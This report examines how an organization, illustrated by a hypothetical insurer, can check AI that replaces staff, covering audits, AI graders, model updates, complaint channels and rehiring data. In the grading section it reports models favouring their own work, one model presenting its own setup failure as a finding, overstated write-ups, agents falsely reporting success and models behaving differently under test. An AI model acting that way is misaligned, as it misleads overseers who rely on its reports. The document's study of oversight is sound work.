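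The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Most approval screens make disagreeing with the AI take more effort than agreeing. An insurance claims handler, for example, can accept the AI's decision with one click but may have to write out reasons and recalculate the payment to change it. Requiring equal effort for both would be an easy improvement.

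Measured rates of automation bias vary a lot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants in both groups made an identification, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong suggestion was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment did not test errors of omission. Its participants had also given their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the rates may differ for a handler who sees the AI's proposal before reading the file and has no answer of their own to defend.

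The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that people under time pressure relied on automation more in some earlier experiments and less in others.

Reviews are rushed because careful review is expensive. If handlers spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 monthly claims, the insurer would need about ten of them, at $52,000 a month, and its $60,000 saving would shrink to $8,000. At one minute a claim, one handler could approve nearly all of them, and the insurer would keep most of its saving. Managers therefore have a strong reason to prefer the fast review, and they would not immediately see that it was catching fewer errors.

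Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading claims is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over, but the effect probably does. Reviewers would then become less reliable as the AI improves and makes fewer errors. They may also lose the skill to recognize a mistake if they no longer handle claims themselves.

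The insurer can measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss by adding claims with known mistakes to their work, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners. Suppose it plants 50 wrong decisions and the reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If they also find 21 real mistakes in 1,000 claims, the true number is probably about 30. Without that correction, an AI that errs on 3% of claims would appear to err on about 2%, the same as the handlers in this example. In an audit, the insurer should also mix the AI's decisions with the handlers' and hide who made each one, so that any leniency applies to both.

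*Trusting the Tool* summarizes research finding that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This also uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it suits a sample better than the full 10,000. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people rely on the AI more, and they help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. An explanation probably meets that condition if it quotes the policy clause behind a refusal, but probably not if it is a fluent paragraph about why a fire looks suspicious.

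People may also be worst at checking when the work is hardest. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner et al., 2026), students and academic staff worked on four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. Accuracy fell from 95% on the simplest problem to 48% on the hardest, while confidence in the answers stayed high. This is weak evidence, since each round had 21 to 36 participants and the study had no comparison group without AI.

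### AI as a grader

A second AI could read all 10,000 claims without losing concentration, which would remove the sampling problem. The main worry is that it may miss the same errors as the first AI or judge that AI's work too favourably.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard it sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so they would have recommended themselves to an organization that asked them to compare their work with that of the people they might replace.

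In an earlier round of the same tests, self-assessment failed in another way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader that read only the write-up would have had little chance of spotting the mistake. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test that asked models to invent a training technique. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human technique, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

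It is less clear why models favour their own work. heise online's *AI systems prefer their own texts* describes a study at Charles University in Prague in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones 89% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Part of such a preference could reflect real quality. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which a bias remained after researchers allowed for quality, and in which it extended to other models from the same family. A model may also favour a certain style and write in it for that reason. The cause matters less to the insurer than the bias towards related models, since a grader from the same supplier may not be independent.

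Waiting for better models may not solve this. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall but overestimate their own accuracy. Some ways of disguising who wrote an answer helped, but others didn't.

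The most encouraging evidence for using AI graders comes from *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026). They had four models write drafts that broke an explicit instruction, then offered each model an edit that an automatic checker had confirmed would fix the problem. The models showed little or no bias toward keeping their own drafts. This suggests giving a grader narrow questions with definite answers, such as "Does this payment exceed the policy limit?" rather than "Was this decision fair?", though the insurer's most expensive mistakes probably involve the second kind of question.

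An imperfect grader can still help decide which claims people should read. Suppose the AI makes 300 mistakes a month and an independent grader catches 80% of them, or 240. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,700 correct decisions, it adds 485 false alarms. People would then find those 240 mistakes by reading 725 claims, which takes about 120 hours.

The grader misses many more mistakes if it shares the first AI's misunderstandings. If half of the 300 mistakes come from a policy clause that both systems misread, the grader catches 80% of the other half and misses 180 in total. Its output wouldn't reveal this, so the insurer would find out only if people also read a random sample of the claims the grader had passed.

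### When the model or the claims change

The AI's error rate can rise after any of these checks, even if the AI itself doesn't change. It does much worse on unusual claims, so if a bad storm season raised their number from 200 to 800 a month, total mistakes would rise from 245 to about 370. Counting how many claims of each type arrive each month costs almost nothing and would warn the insurer well before it had checked enough claims to measure the increase in mistakes.

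A supplier can also change the model. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. If the insurer needs eight months to collect enough claims and the supplier updates the model every four months, the sample mixes two or three versions, and the insurer never collects enough claims to finish checking any of them.

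The insurer would do better to test each new version on its own old claims than to rely on a general benchmark. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equal scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Hong found a gap of 17 points between them on Epoch's real tasks. The insurer could keep a set of perhaps 1,000 old claims for which experienced people have agreed on the right decision. Running a new version on them before it goes live would cost about $4,000 each time. Some claims should be run more than once, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The insurer also has to keep replacing the old claims, because they will gradually stop resembling new ones. Another limitation is that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

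Between updates, the insurer needs a rule for when to investigate the AI's performance. Workshop participants called for thresholds that would trigger a review. One option is to check 400 random claims a month, which takes 67 hours, and to investigate whenever 14 or more are wrong. If the AI's error rate is 2%, as the handlers' was, this gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule raises an alarm in only about a third of months, but the chance of at least one alarm within six months is about 90%. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

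### The Epic sepsis model

In a well-known case from medicine, a widely used AI system ran for a long time before an outsider published a thorough check. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was much simpler than today's language models, and it advised doctors without replacing them.

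In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays, and about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

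Doctors recognized many of these patients without help, so Wong and colleagues also counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of patients with sepsis. This count is a better measure of the model's value than accuracy alone. Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. That may explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and the study's, but it also means that Epic's figures were a poor guide for hospitals that had not tuned the model.

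The coronavirus pandemic then changed the mix of patients. In a separate count across 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The hospital could do so easily because its doctors had never stopped diagnosing sepsis themselves.

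Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later examined what the model's predictions had been based on. On the same scale as before, Epic's model scored 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 0.62 when only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It scored 0.53 on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a sign that the doctor already suspects an infection. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore probably came from the doctors' own suspicions, which were reflected in the records.

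The insurer could make the same mistake. If its AI reads notes in which a handler has already questioned a claim, its fraud scores will look accurate for as long as handlers keep writing such notes. An audit from that period would not predict how well the AI does after the handlers leave.

### Gaps that practitioners report

Much of the difficulty in checking AI comes from the organizations that use it. Participants told Rao and colleagues that it is often unclear what to monitor and how, and some asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. One said that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results, as the insurer would if it treated 300 clean claims as proof of safety. Others mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. These comments are good evidence that the problems exist, but they give little indication of how common the problems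 are, because participants spoke anonymously and nobody counted how many shared each view.

Incentives partly explain why organizations don't check the AI's work more thoroughly. Participants cited the cost of comprehensive monitoring, competitive pressure to move fast, and approval procedures that can delay a study of real users for months. Some firms also lack the staff. One participant warned that an organization with too few AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. At the insurer, the people best able to judge claims are the handlers, whose salaries the company was trying to save.

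Organizations may not know which work AI is doing. Participants described employees who use AI services on personal accounts for some of their work, even when their employer provides approved tools. If a handler pasted difficult claims from the holdout into a private chatbot, this would contaminate the insurer's comparison, because the holdout is meant to contain only claims handled without AI.

Another participant was unsure what the plan was once monitoring detected an anomaly. At the insurer, finding 14 mistakes in a sample of 400 achieves little unless someone has the authority and budget to order the larger check that should follow.

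## Hearing about failures from staff, customers and outsiders

An audit mostly finds the kinds of mistake the auditors thought to look for, and the team running the AI mainly sees the measures it chose at the start, which may not cover a problem nobody expected. People outside the AI project run into the other mistakes first. At an insurer that uses AI to handle claims, for example, a claimant whose kitchen flooded knows that the AI misread the plumber's report. A builder who does repairs for the insurer may notice that it has stopped paying to dry out walls, and phone staff hear from the same callers three times in a week.

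These reports are one-sided. A claimant whom the AI underpays may complain, but one whom it overpays will probably keep quiet, so the insurer could lose a lot of money on overpayments without receiving any complaints. Staff have a reason to dwell on the AI's faults because they have jobs to protect. The insurer therefore can't work out an error rate from complaints, but it can use them to decide which claims to check. Five similar complaints in a month would justify rereading a sample of claims of that kind.

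### What stops bad news

There is little direct evidence of how warnings get lost inside AI projects, but the problem is familiar from other failures. At ANZ, an Australian bank, independent reviewers interviewed more than 110 staff about bullying and other misconduct in its markets business. According to The Star's *Regulator, investigation slam ANZ risk culture* (2025), a significant number of employees said they had raised concerns with managers, yet the misconduct had persisted. In *Culture eats compliance for breakfast*, Priest recalls blowing the whistle at an insurance company that had documented procedures for raising concerns but a culture that rewarded silence. Priest's is one person's account, and neither case involved AI, but both suggest that a written procedure isn't enough.

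The executive who sponsors an AI system often also chooses the measures and presents the results. Suppose the insurer's sponsor has promised the board savings of $60,000 a month. A handler who notices odd refusals tells a team leader, and the report then has to pass through the head of department, the sponsor and the chief executive to reach the board. Each of these four managers has a reason to wait for more evidence, because a false alarm would be embarrassing and even a correct report would be unwelcome. If each passes on 70% of such reports, only about 24% reach the board (0.7⁴), even if nobody lies. Managers may also soften the reports they pass on, so that "the AI is refusing valid claims" becomes "some early problems with refusals".

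The supplier often provides the dashboard that its customer uses to track the AI's performance. It has little reason to show figures that could lose it the contract, and it may not have the most important ones. For example, an insurer's supplier can count claims processed, seconds per claim and how often handlers overrule the AI, but it doesn't receive the insurer's complaint letters. Handlers may overrule the AI less often because it has improved or because they have stopped checking its decisions. The insurer can avoid some of these problems by requiring the supplier to hand over a record of every decision, which the insurer's own staff can match with complaints. Asking the AI about its own performance is no substitute, because AI agents sometimes falsely report success.

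A chatbot may also handle complaints. Suppose the claims AI wrongly refuses 100 claims in a month and 20 of the claimants complain. The chatbot closes 15 complaints by repeating the reason for the refusal. The other five go to five different employees, so each sees only one unhappy customer. If the chatbot misreads a policy clause in the same way as the claims AI, it will confirm the wrong refusals. Fewer complaints will reach staff, and the sponsor may present that as a success.

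The staff most likely to recognize a failure may already have left. A claims handler who has settled house fire claims for 20 years can tell when a refusal is strange, but a new employee who has seen only the AI's decisions has nothing to compare them with. Those who stay may worry that criticizing the AI will put them in the next round of job cuts. In a survey by Australia's Finance Sector Union, 70% of finance workers, and 81% of those at Commonwealth Bank, said AI threatened their employment, according to The Australia Today's *Every click is monitored*. Worried employees may be more likely to answer a union's survey. Fear could also lead staff to report problems, though perhaps to their union instead of their manager, as happened at Commonwealth Bank.

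### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, put an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. It also verified customers' identities, handled balance checks and had reportedly cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to MPA's *CBA culls jobs for AI ahead of Productivity Roundtable*. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs and planned to replace 45 of them with the bot.

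Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also says the bank kept refusing to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21, about four weeks after announcing the cuts, the bank reversed them and let the 45 employees choose between staying in their roles, moving to other jobs at the bank and leaving.

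The bank told Information Age that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the roles were therefore not redundant, and that it should have been more thorough. It apologized to the employees and said it was reviewing its internal processes. The August statement did not mention the bot's performance or the 2,000 calls. At the annual meeting in October, the bank's chairman, Paul O'Malley, told one of the employees, "We made a mistake", according to Rose in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*.

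The union's version goes further, saying management admitted it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do* also says the bank's claims about reduced calls did not match the evidence in the dispute. HR Leader, drawing on the Australian Financial Review, wrote that the bank had reportedly been forced to admit that calls had not fallen. That would be the most damaging admission, but the report is second-hand and the bank's statement does not include it.

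The bank's figure and the staff's reports could both have been accurate. Suppose, with invented totals, that staff used to take 50,000 calls a week. If customers then made 5,000 more calls and the bot handled 2,000 that would otherwise have reached staff, staff would take 53,000. The bot would have saved them 2,000 calls, but they would still have 3,000 more than before, and the bank would need enough people to answer all 53,000.

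Even if the figure of 2,000 calls a week is accurate, it seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It comes to about 44 calls a week for each person, or one every 50 minutes in a 37.5-hour week, and a balance check takes much less time than that. The bot may have saved more time by identifying callers before staff picked up, and the bank may have had other reasons to think it needed fewer people. But anyone in the bank who had both numbers could have asked before July whether they justified the cuts.

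If the union is right about the overtime, some managers knew that the phones were short of staff while others were cutting jobs there. In that case, either the information did not reach the second group properly or that group gave it too little weight. The union let employees raise problems without going through their managers, and the tribunal could press the bank for answers. In a separate dispute about moving jobs to India, the bank first denied directly replacing Australian jobs. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*, the Commission then directed the bank to carry out a review, which found that two roles were going offshore.

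Many workers have no such route. Union members make up 13.1% of workers in Australia and 9.9% in the United States, according to American Banker. Commonwealth Bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff, according to Information Age, so most of the people who could notice rising calls would have remained even if all 45 had gone. If the hypothetical insurer dismissed all 20 of its handlers, none would be left to notice problems.

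The bank reversed a decision about jobs, but its statement gave no sign that staff would again do the tasks the bank had given the bot. The case is also weak evidence that the bot did those tasks badly. Kathryn Sullivan, who had spent 25 years at the bank and had written scripts and tested responses for another of its chatbots, told the annual meeting that some of the jobs offered back were different from the original ones.

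The bank has since classified AI as a "material risk type" and set up a committee to oversee it, according to iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*. Willing (2026) reports in *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* that the bank is also spending A$140 million on customer service, including specialist staff for complex cases. It is unclear whether the dispute influenced either decision.

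### Forty campaigns against algorithms

When warnings fail inside an organization, outsiders sometimes campaign in public. Johnson and colleagues looked for such campaigns in research articles, web searches and three databases of AI incidents, and asked activists and academics for more. Because their first list leaned towards the United States and Europe, they also searched for cases elsewhere. A case qualified if an organization had abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm, or if critics had called on it to do so. From these they picked 40 that covered different fields and had enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. They stopped adding cases once new ones yielded no new themes. The 40 range from chatbots to software that predicts crime, and 16 took place outside the United States.

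Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases:

1. **Discovery.** People learn that an algorithm exists or that it causes harm. Pittsburgh tried out software for predicting crime for more than a year before the public knew.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled out assessments for 1,200 patients, to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their care.
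3. **Dissemination.** Critics take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue.** The organization answers its critics, sometimes by denying the harm or attacking the person who reported it.
5. **Decision.** The organization repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. **Death.** The organization moves away from the algorithm and people seek redress. Most organizations that had used an abandoned algorithm did not reconsider its past decisions.

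The order of the phases varies, and some cases can repeat or skip phases. The last phase matters to the insurer because the claimants it had already refused would remain unpaid if it only switched off its AI.

The US National Eating Disorders Association went through most of these phases in about a week. In February 2022 it had released Tessa, a chatbot meant to help people cope with worries about eating and their bodies. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the association had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionize, and that it intended to direct people to Tessa. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice president of the association publicly accused her of lying, then deleted and retracted the comment. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would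 shut Tessa down. Helpline staff might have spotted the bad advice sooner, but it is unclear whether they ever saw Tessa's conversations.

The time it took organizations to stop ranged from days to years, as these examples from the study show.

| Algorithm | Who raised the problem | When the organization stopped using it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam grading in the UK | Students | One week after the results came out |
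| Lee-Luda, a Korean chatbot | Users | 20 days after launch |
| Tessa | An activist | 15 months after launch, two days after her post |
| Child welfare screening in Oregon | Journalists | Four years into a pilot, two weeks after their story |
| Home care hours in Arkansas | People who lost care | After three years and a court ruling |
| Cash assistance in Jordan | Human Rights Watch | Still in use in 2024, five years after launch |

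These totals include both the time before anyone exposes the problem and the time the organization takes to act. For Tessa and the Oregon tool, nearly all the delay came before publication, and a good reporting channel might have shortened it. In Arkansas, a better channel would have helped much less because the state already knew about the complaints.

Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether and how quickly organizations abandoned an algorithm. Organizations dropped consumer products sooner than systems that made decisions about people who might not know an algorithm was involved. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to abandon than algorithms on which other processes depended. For example, when courts ruled against algorithms that assessed eligibility for care, officials had to train human assessors quickly. Early public notice, outsiders' ability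 to test a system and visible media criticism also made abandonment more likely or faster. Critics could also organize against a system's purpose, such as cutting spending on care, if its owner had stated it openly.

The seventh factor is the law. Banning a particular use through new rules took less time than challenging an algorithm in court under existing law. Lawyers for people who received home care in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

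The hypothetical insurer would be in the slower group in most of these comparisons. Its claimants may not know that an AI refused them, they can't test the AI, and the insurer's payments depend on it. A claimant who complains alone may also get a settlement without the insurer fixing the cause. Johnson and colleagues found that disputes resolved in private were less likely to lead to a system being fixed or abandoned.

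The study relied on public documents, so it would have missed a company that heard from its own staff and quietly switched off a bad system. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how much publicity matters, and it can't show how often internal warnings succeed. Publicity may also not have caused the quick shutdowns, since the worst failures attract the most attention and might have led to a quick shutdown anyway. Johnson and colleagues suspect that organizations had reasons they did not make public, such as pressure from shareholders or the cost of the system.

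### Building a reporting channel and testing it

The insurer needs someone outside the AI project to receive reports, ideally someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings. An experienced handler working half-time would cost $2,500 a month, about 4% of the $60,000 saving. This person needs the authority to order a check of the claims in question and to take the results directly to the board, or the reports will still go unaddressed.

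Claimants need to know that an AI decided their claim, and to be able to reach a person without going through a chatbot first. Staff need a way to report anonymously, such as the one the Finance Sector Union offered Commonwealth Bank's employees. Anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, so the insurer should also protect people who give their names. Everyone who reports a problem should hear what happened to it, since people who get no answer are unlikely to report the next one.

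The insurer also needs to decide in advance how many complaints will trigger a check. If it normally gets ten complaints a month about refused claims, and they arrive independently, a month with 18 or more would occur by chance about once in six years. If the underlying rate doubled to 20, the insurer would reach that threshold in about 70% of months. Counting complaints takes far less work than rereading thousands of claims. A storm could produce a burst of complaints without any change in the AI, so staff should check the claims before blaming the AI.

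All of this assumes that complaints get through, which the insurer can test by making some. Canada's Auditor General tested human staff this way, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Tax agency looking at AI, training to help call centre staff* (2025). The office called the tax agency's contact centres over four months and found serious problems with the answers. An official later told members of parliament that the agency was looking at automation to improve accuracy. If the agency automates, the same test could show whether the answers get better.

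The insurer's test would follow each complaint until it reached the person responsible for acting on it. The insurer might send ten test complaints by phone, ten by letter and ten through the chatbot, each about a decision it already knows to be wrong. If nine phone complaints, three letters and no chatbot complaints reached that person within two weeks, the overall figure of 12 out of 30 would hide the chatbot's failure. Ten tests per route are too few to give a precise rate, but zero out of ten is reason enough to have a person review complaints made through the chatbot.

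The insurer can also test its complaint channel using real mistakes instead of fake complaints. If an audit finds 40 wrongful refusals, the insurer can search its records for any contact from those claimants. Suppose 12 had complained, and three of their complaints had reached someone with the authority to investigate. The records may show where the other nine stopped. Even a perfect channel would have missed 28 of the 40 mistakes, because those claimants never complained.

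The insurer should run the first tests before the handover, while experienced handlers can still judge whether a complaint got the right response. It should repeat them whenever the supplier updates the chatbot, because an update can block a route that used to work.

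## How often firms take work back, and what it costs

Published figures for how often employers rehire after AI-related job cuts range from about 5% to more than two-thirds, partly because they are percentages of different things.

The lowest figure comes from personnel records. Visier, which sells software for analyzing workforce data, reports in *Layoff Boomerangs* that employers eventually rehired 5.3% of the people they had laid off. The other figures come from surveys. Robert Half, a staffing firm, surveyed hiring managers for its ResponseSource release *Is the UK set for a wave of AI correction recruitment?* (2026). Careerminds, which firms pay to help laid-off staff find new jobs, surveyed human resources (HR) professionals for *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Orgvue, a workforce software company, surveyed organizations, according to HRTechEdge's *AI layoffs backfire*. SHL, which sells tests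 for assessing staff, surveyed workers, and Joshua Hong reported the results for Fortune in *'AI rebounding'* (2026).

| Source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organizations | The same employer rehired 5.3% of people it had laid off for any reason |
| Robert Half's release | Hiring managers in the US and Canada | 32% (US) and 34% (Canada) of managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later refilled it or a similar one |
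| Orgvue's survey | Organizations | 32% of those that cut jobs expecting AI savings later rehired |
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% of organizations with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles |
| SHL's survey | Employed adults in the US | 19.1% of all respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |

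### Shares of firms, jobs and people

Suppose ten insurers each replace 20 handlers with AI, so 200 people lose their jobs. Seven insurers never hire a handler again. The other three refill ten, four and one of the jobs, and six of those 15 jobs go to the people who held them before. Then 30% of the insurers have refilled at least one job, but only 10% have refilled a quarter or more. Across all ten insurers, 7.5% of the jobs have been refilled and 3% of the people have been rehired. A survey like Robert Half's would report a figure close to 30%, while Visier's method would give 3%.

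This does not explain the Careerminds figure. Refilling a quarter of the roles is a stricter test than refilling one role, yet Careerminds found twice as many organizations that had done it. The difference may come from who was surveyed, since HR staff see rehiring across a whole company, while a hiring manager may know only about one team. It is unclear which survey is more accurate. Careerminds also reports that only 2.1% of companies waited more than a year to rehire, but it asked about layoffs in the previous 12 months, so hardly any of the companies could have waited that long.

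Robert Half has described its results in two ways. In its release, the 32% is a share of US managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI. *The AI hiring paradox*, an article on the company's site, says that 3 in 10 employers cut positions after implementing AI and later added them back, which sounds like a share of all employers. Both could be true only if nearly every employer had cut jobs because of AI. That is unlikely, since only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced headcount while moving to AI, according to TechSpot. The release's narrower wording is therefore more plausible.

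SHL's figure is the hardest to believe. *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the survey ran in June and July 2026 and covered 1,029 employed adults in the US and 1,007 in the UK, where the share was 13%. Roughly 160 million Americans have jobs, so the US share of 19.1% would be about 30 million people. Yet Challenger counted only 54,836 announced job cuts in which US employers cited AI in 2025, and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. Those totals leave out unannounced cuts, but they would have to miss more than 99% of AI-related cuts to fit SHL's result.

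Some of SHL's respondents may have counted the loss of a few tasks as being replaced, or answered carelessly. The polling company Gallup found in early 2026 that only 1% of laid-off US workers named AI as the main cause. But Gallup asked people who were still out of work, so it would have missed anyone whose employer had already taken them back. The headline on Hong's article wrongly describes SHL's figure as a share of "workers replaced by AI", when it is a share of everyone in the US sample. The figure also counts people who were invited to return, some of whom may not have been rehired.

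### Rehiring while the AI keeps the work

None of these sources directly measures work taken back from AI. Rehiring is a poor substitute measure because firms also restore roles for reasons other than AI's performance. HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives the reasons from Robert Half's Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers. The two most common, at 38% each, were that AI needed more human oversight than expected and that business demand had grown. In addition, 37% said their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools.

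When a firm hires people to oversee the AI or to meet growing demand, the AI may still do all the work it did before. If a team never really adopted the tools, the AI may never have done the work. Other answers fit better with people taking work back. For example, 36% said the role needed knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. Staff counts can also include promotions. Hong reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers after its AI quality tools fell short.

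Visier's records don't depend on what people remember or choose to admit, but they cover layoffs of every kind. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*, a summary on a news aggregator, says the records run from 2018 to 2024 and count people whose former employer rehired them within 15 months. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so few of these layoffs can have had much to do with today's AI. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports that the rehiring rate was fairly stable from 2018 and then rose, and that Visier could not tell why.

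Employers were rehiring some of the people they laid off long before they could attribute layoffs to AI, so the 5.3% is best treated as a rough background rate. It also excludes new people hired to do the old jobs. A survey of AI-related cuts would be more informative if it also measured how often the same managers refilled roles they had cut for other reasons. If that share were also about a third, we could learn little about AI from Robert Half's result.

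Job advertisements have similar limits. Robert Half suggests in a release that rehiring may be spreading to Britain, and mentions that UK job postings in IT rose 42% between the first and second quarters of 2026. But postings also rose 25% in logistics and 21% in utilities, and the figures include vacancies opened for any reason. A better study would follow the advertisements of firms that announced AI-related cuts and compare them with those of similar firms that cut jobs for other reasons. Even that study would show only which jobs the firms wanted to fill, not whether the AI had stopped doing them.

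The most direct evidence of a reversal would be the share of cases that people handle without AI, before and after the supposed change. Any insurer that uses AI to handle claims could calculate this from its logs. The measure would also show work returning to people even if the firm hired no one. Firms rarely publish this kind of figure, but Klarna reported its AI assistant's share of customer inquiries, which stayed at two-thirds while the company talked about bringing people back.

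### Who produces the figures

Robert Half earns money when employers hire. SHL, Visier and Orgvue sell products meant to help employers make better staffing decisions, and Careerminds promotes a planning tool at the end of its report. All of them benefit if employers believe firms are cutting jobs carelessly and regretting it. This may affect which questions they ask and how they present the answers, though it doesn't make their figures false.

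Careerminds reports that 30.9% of organizations said AI redundancies cost more than they saved, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% saved money. The heading above these figures puts the share that lost money at 75%, apparently by including the organizations that broke even and rounding up.

Employers have the opposite incentive. An executive who promised savings from AI has little reason to announce that the company has refilled the jobs, and can easily give them new titles. An anonymous survey may therefore include reversals that company statements leave out. Robert Half's US and Canadian results and Orgvue's are all about a third, so a substantial minority of firms that cut jobs because of AI have plausibly refilled at least one, although the surveys could share a bias. The share of jobs that came back is probably much lower, and the share of work that people took back from AI is unknown.

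### Forecasts from Forrester and Gartner

News reports often quote predictions from two research and advisory firms next to the survey results. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecasts that employers will quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, which cites the same predictions, gives the share as "over half".

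In February 2026, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In October, it predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. These forecasts are compatible because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of employees. A company that cuts 100 jobs and refills one would count towards the first figure.

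The forecasts fit the existing data badly. If Careerminds is right that 68% of companies had already refilled at least a quarter of their roles, Gartner's February prediction had come true before Gartner published it. The October prediction would require employers to rehire people after layoffs almost six times as often as they usually do in Visier's records, though over a longer period. Gartner's October release gives no basis for the 30% figure. In it, Gartner says the prediction will come true unless organizations overhaul their workforce planning, and then presents its new framework for doing that.

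Even if the forecasts prove right, they may be weak evidence about AI. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross said broader economic conditions had influenced most recent job cuts. Gartner had estimated in January 2026 that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI making employees more productive. If a company cut jobs because sales were weak but blamed AI, it may rehire when sales recover, and Forrester and Gartner would both count the rehiring as a reversal.

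### What going back costs

A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving work from people to AI, or back. It doesn't include the difference in running costs, such as the $60,000 a month the insurer would stop saving if it went back to employing 20 handlers. The sources above give figures for only two costs of going back, recruitment and higher pay.

The Society for Human Resource Management, a professional association, put the average cost of hiring someone below executive level at $5,475 in 2025, according to the recruitment firm KORE1. That figure covers all such hiring. Rehiring a former employee may cost less, because the employer already knows how well they work and how to reach them.

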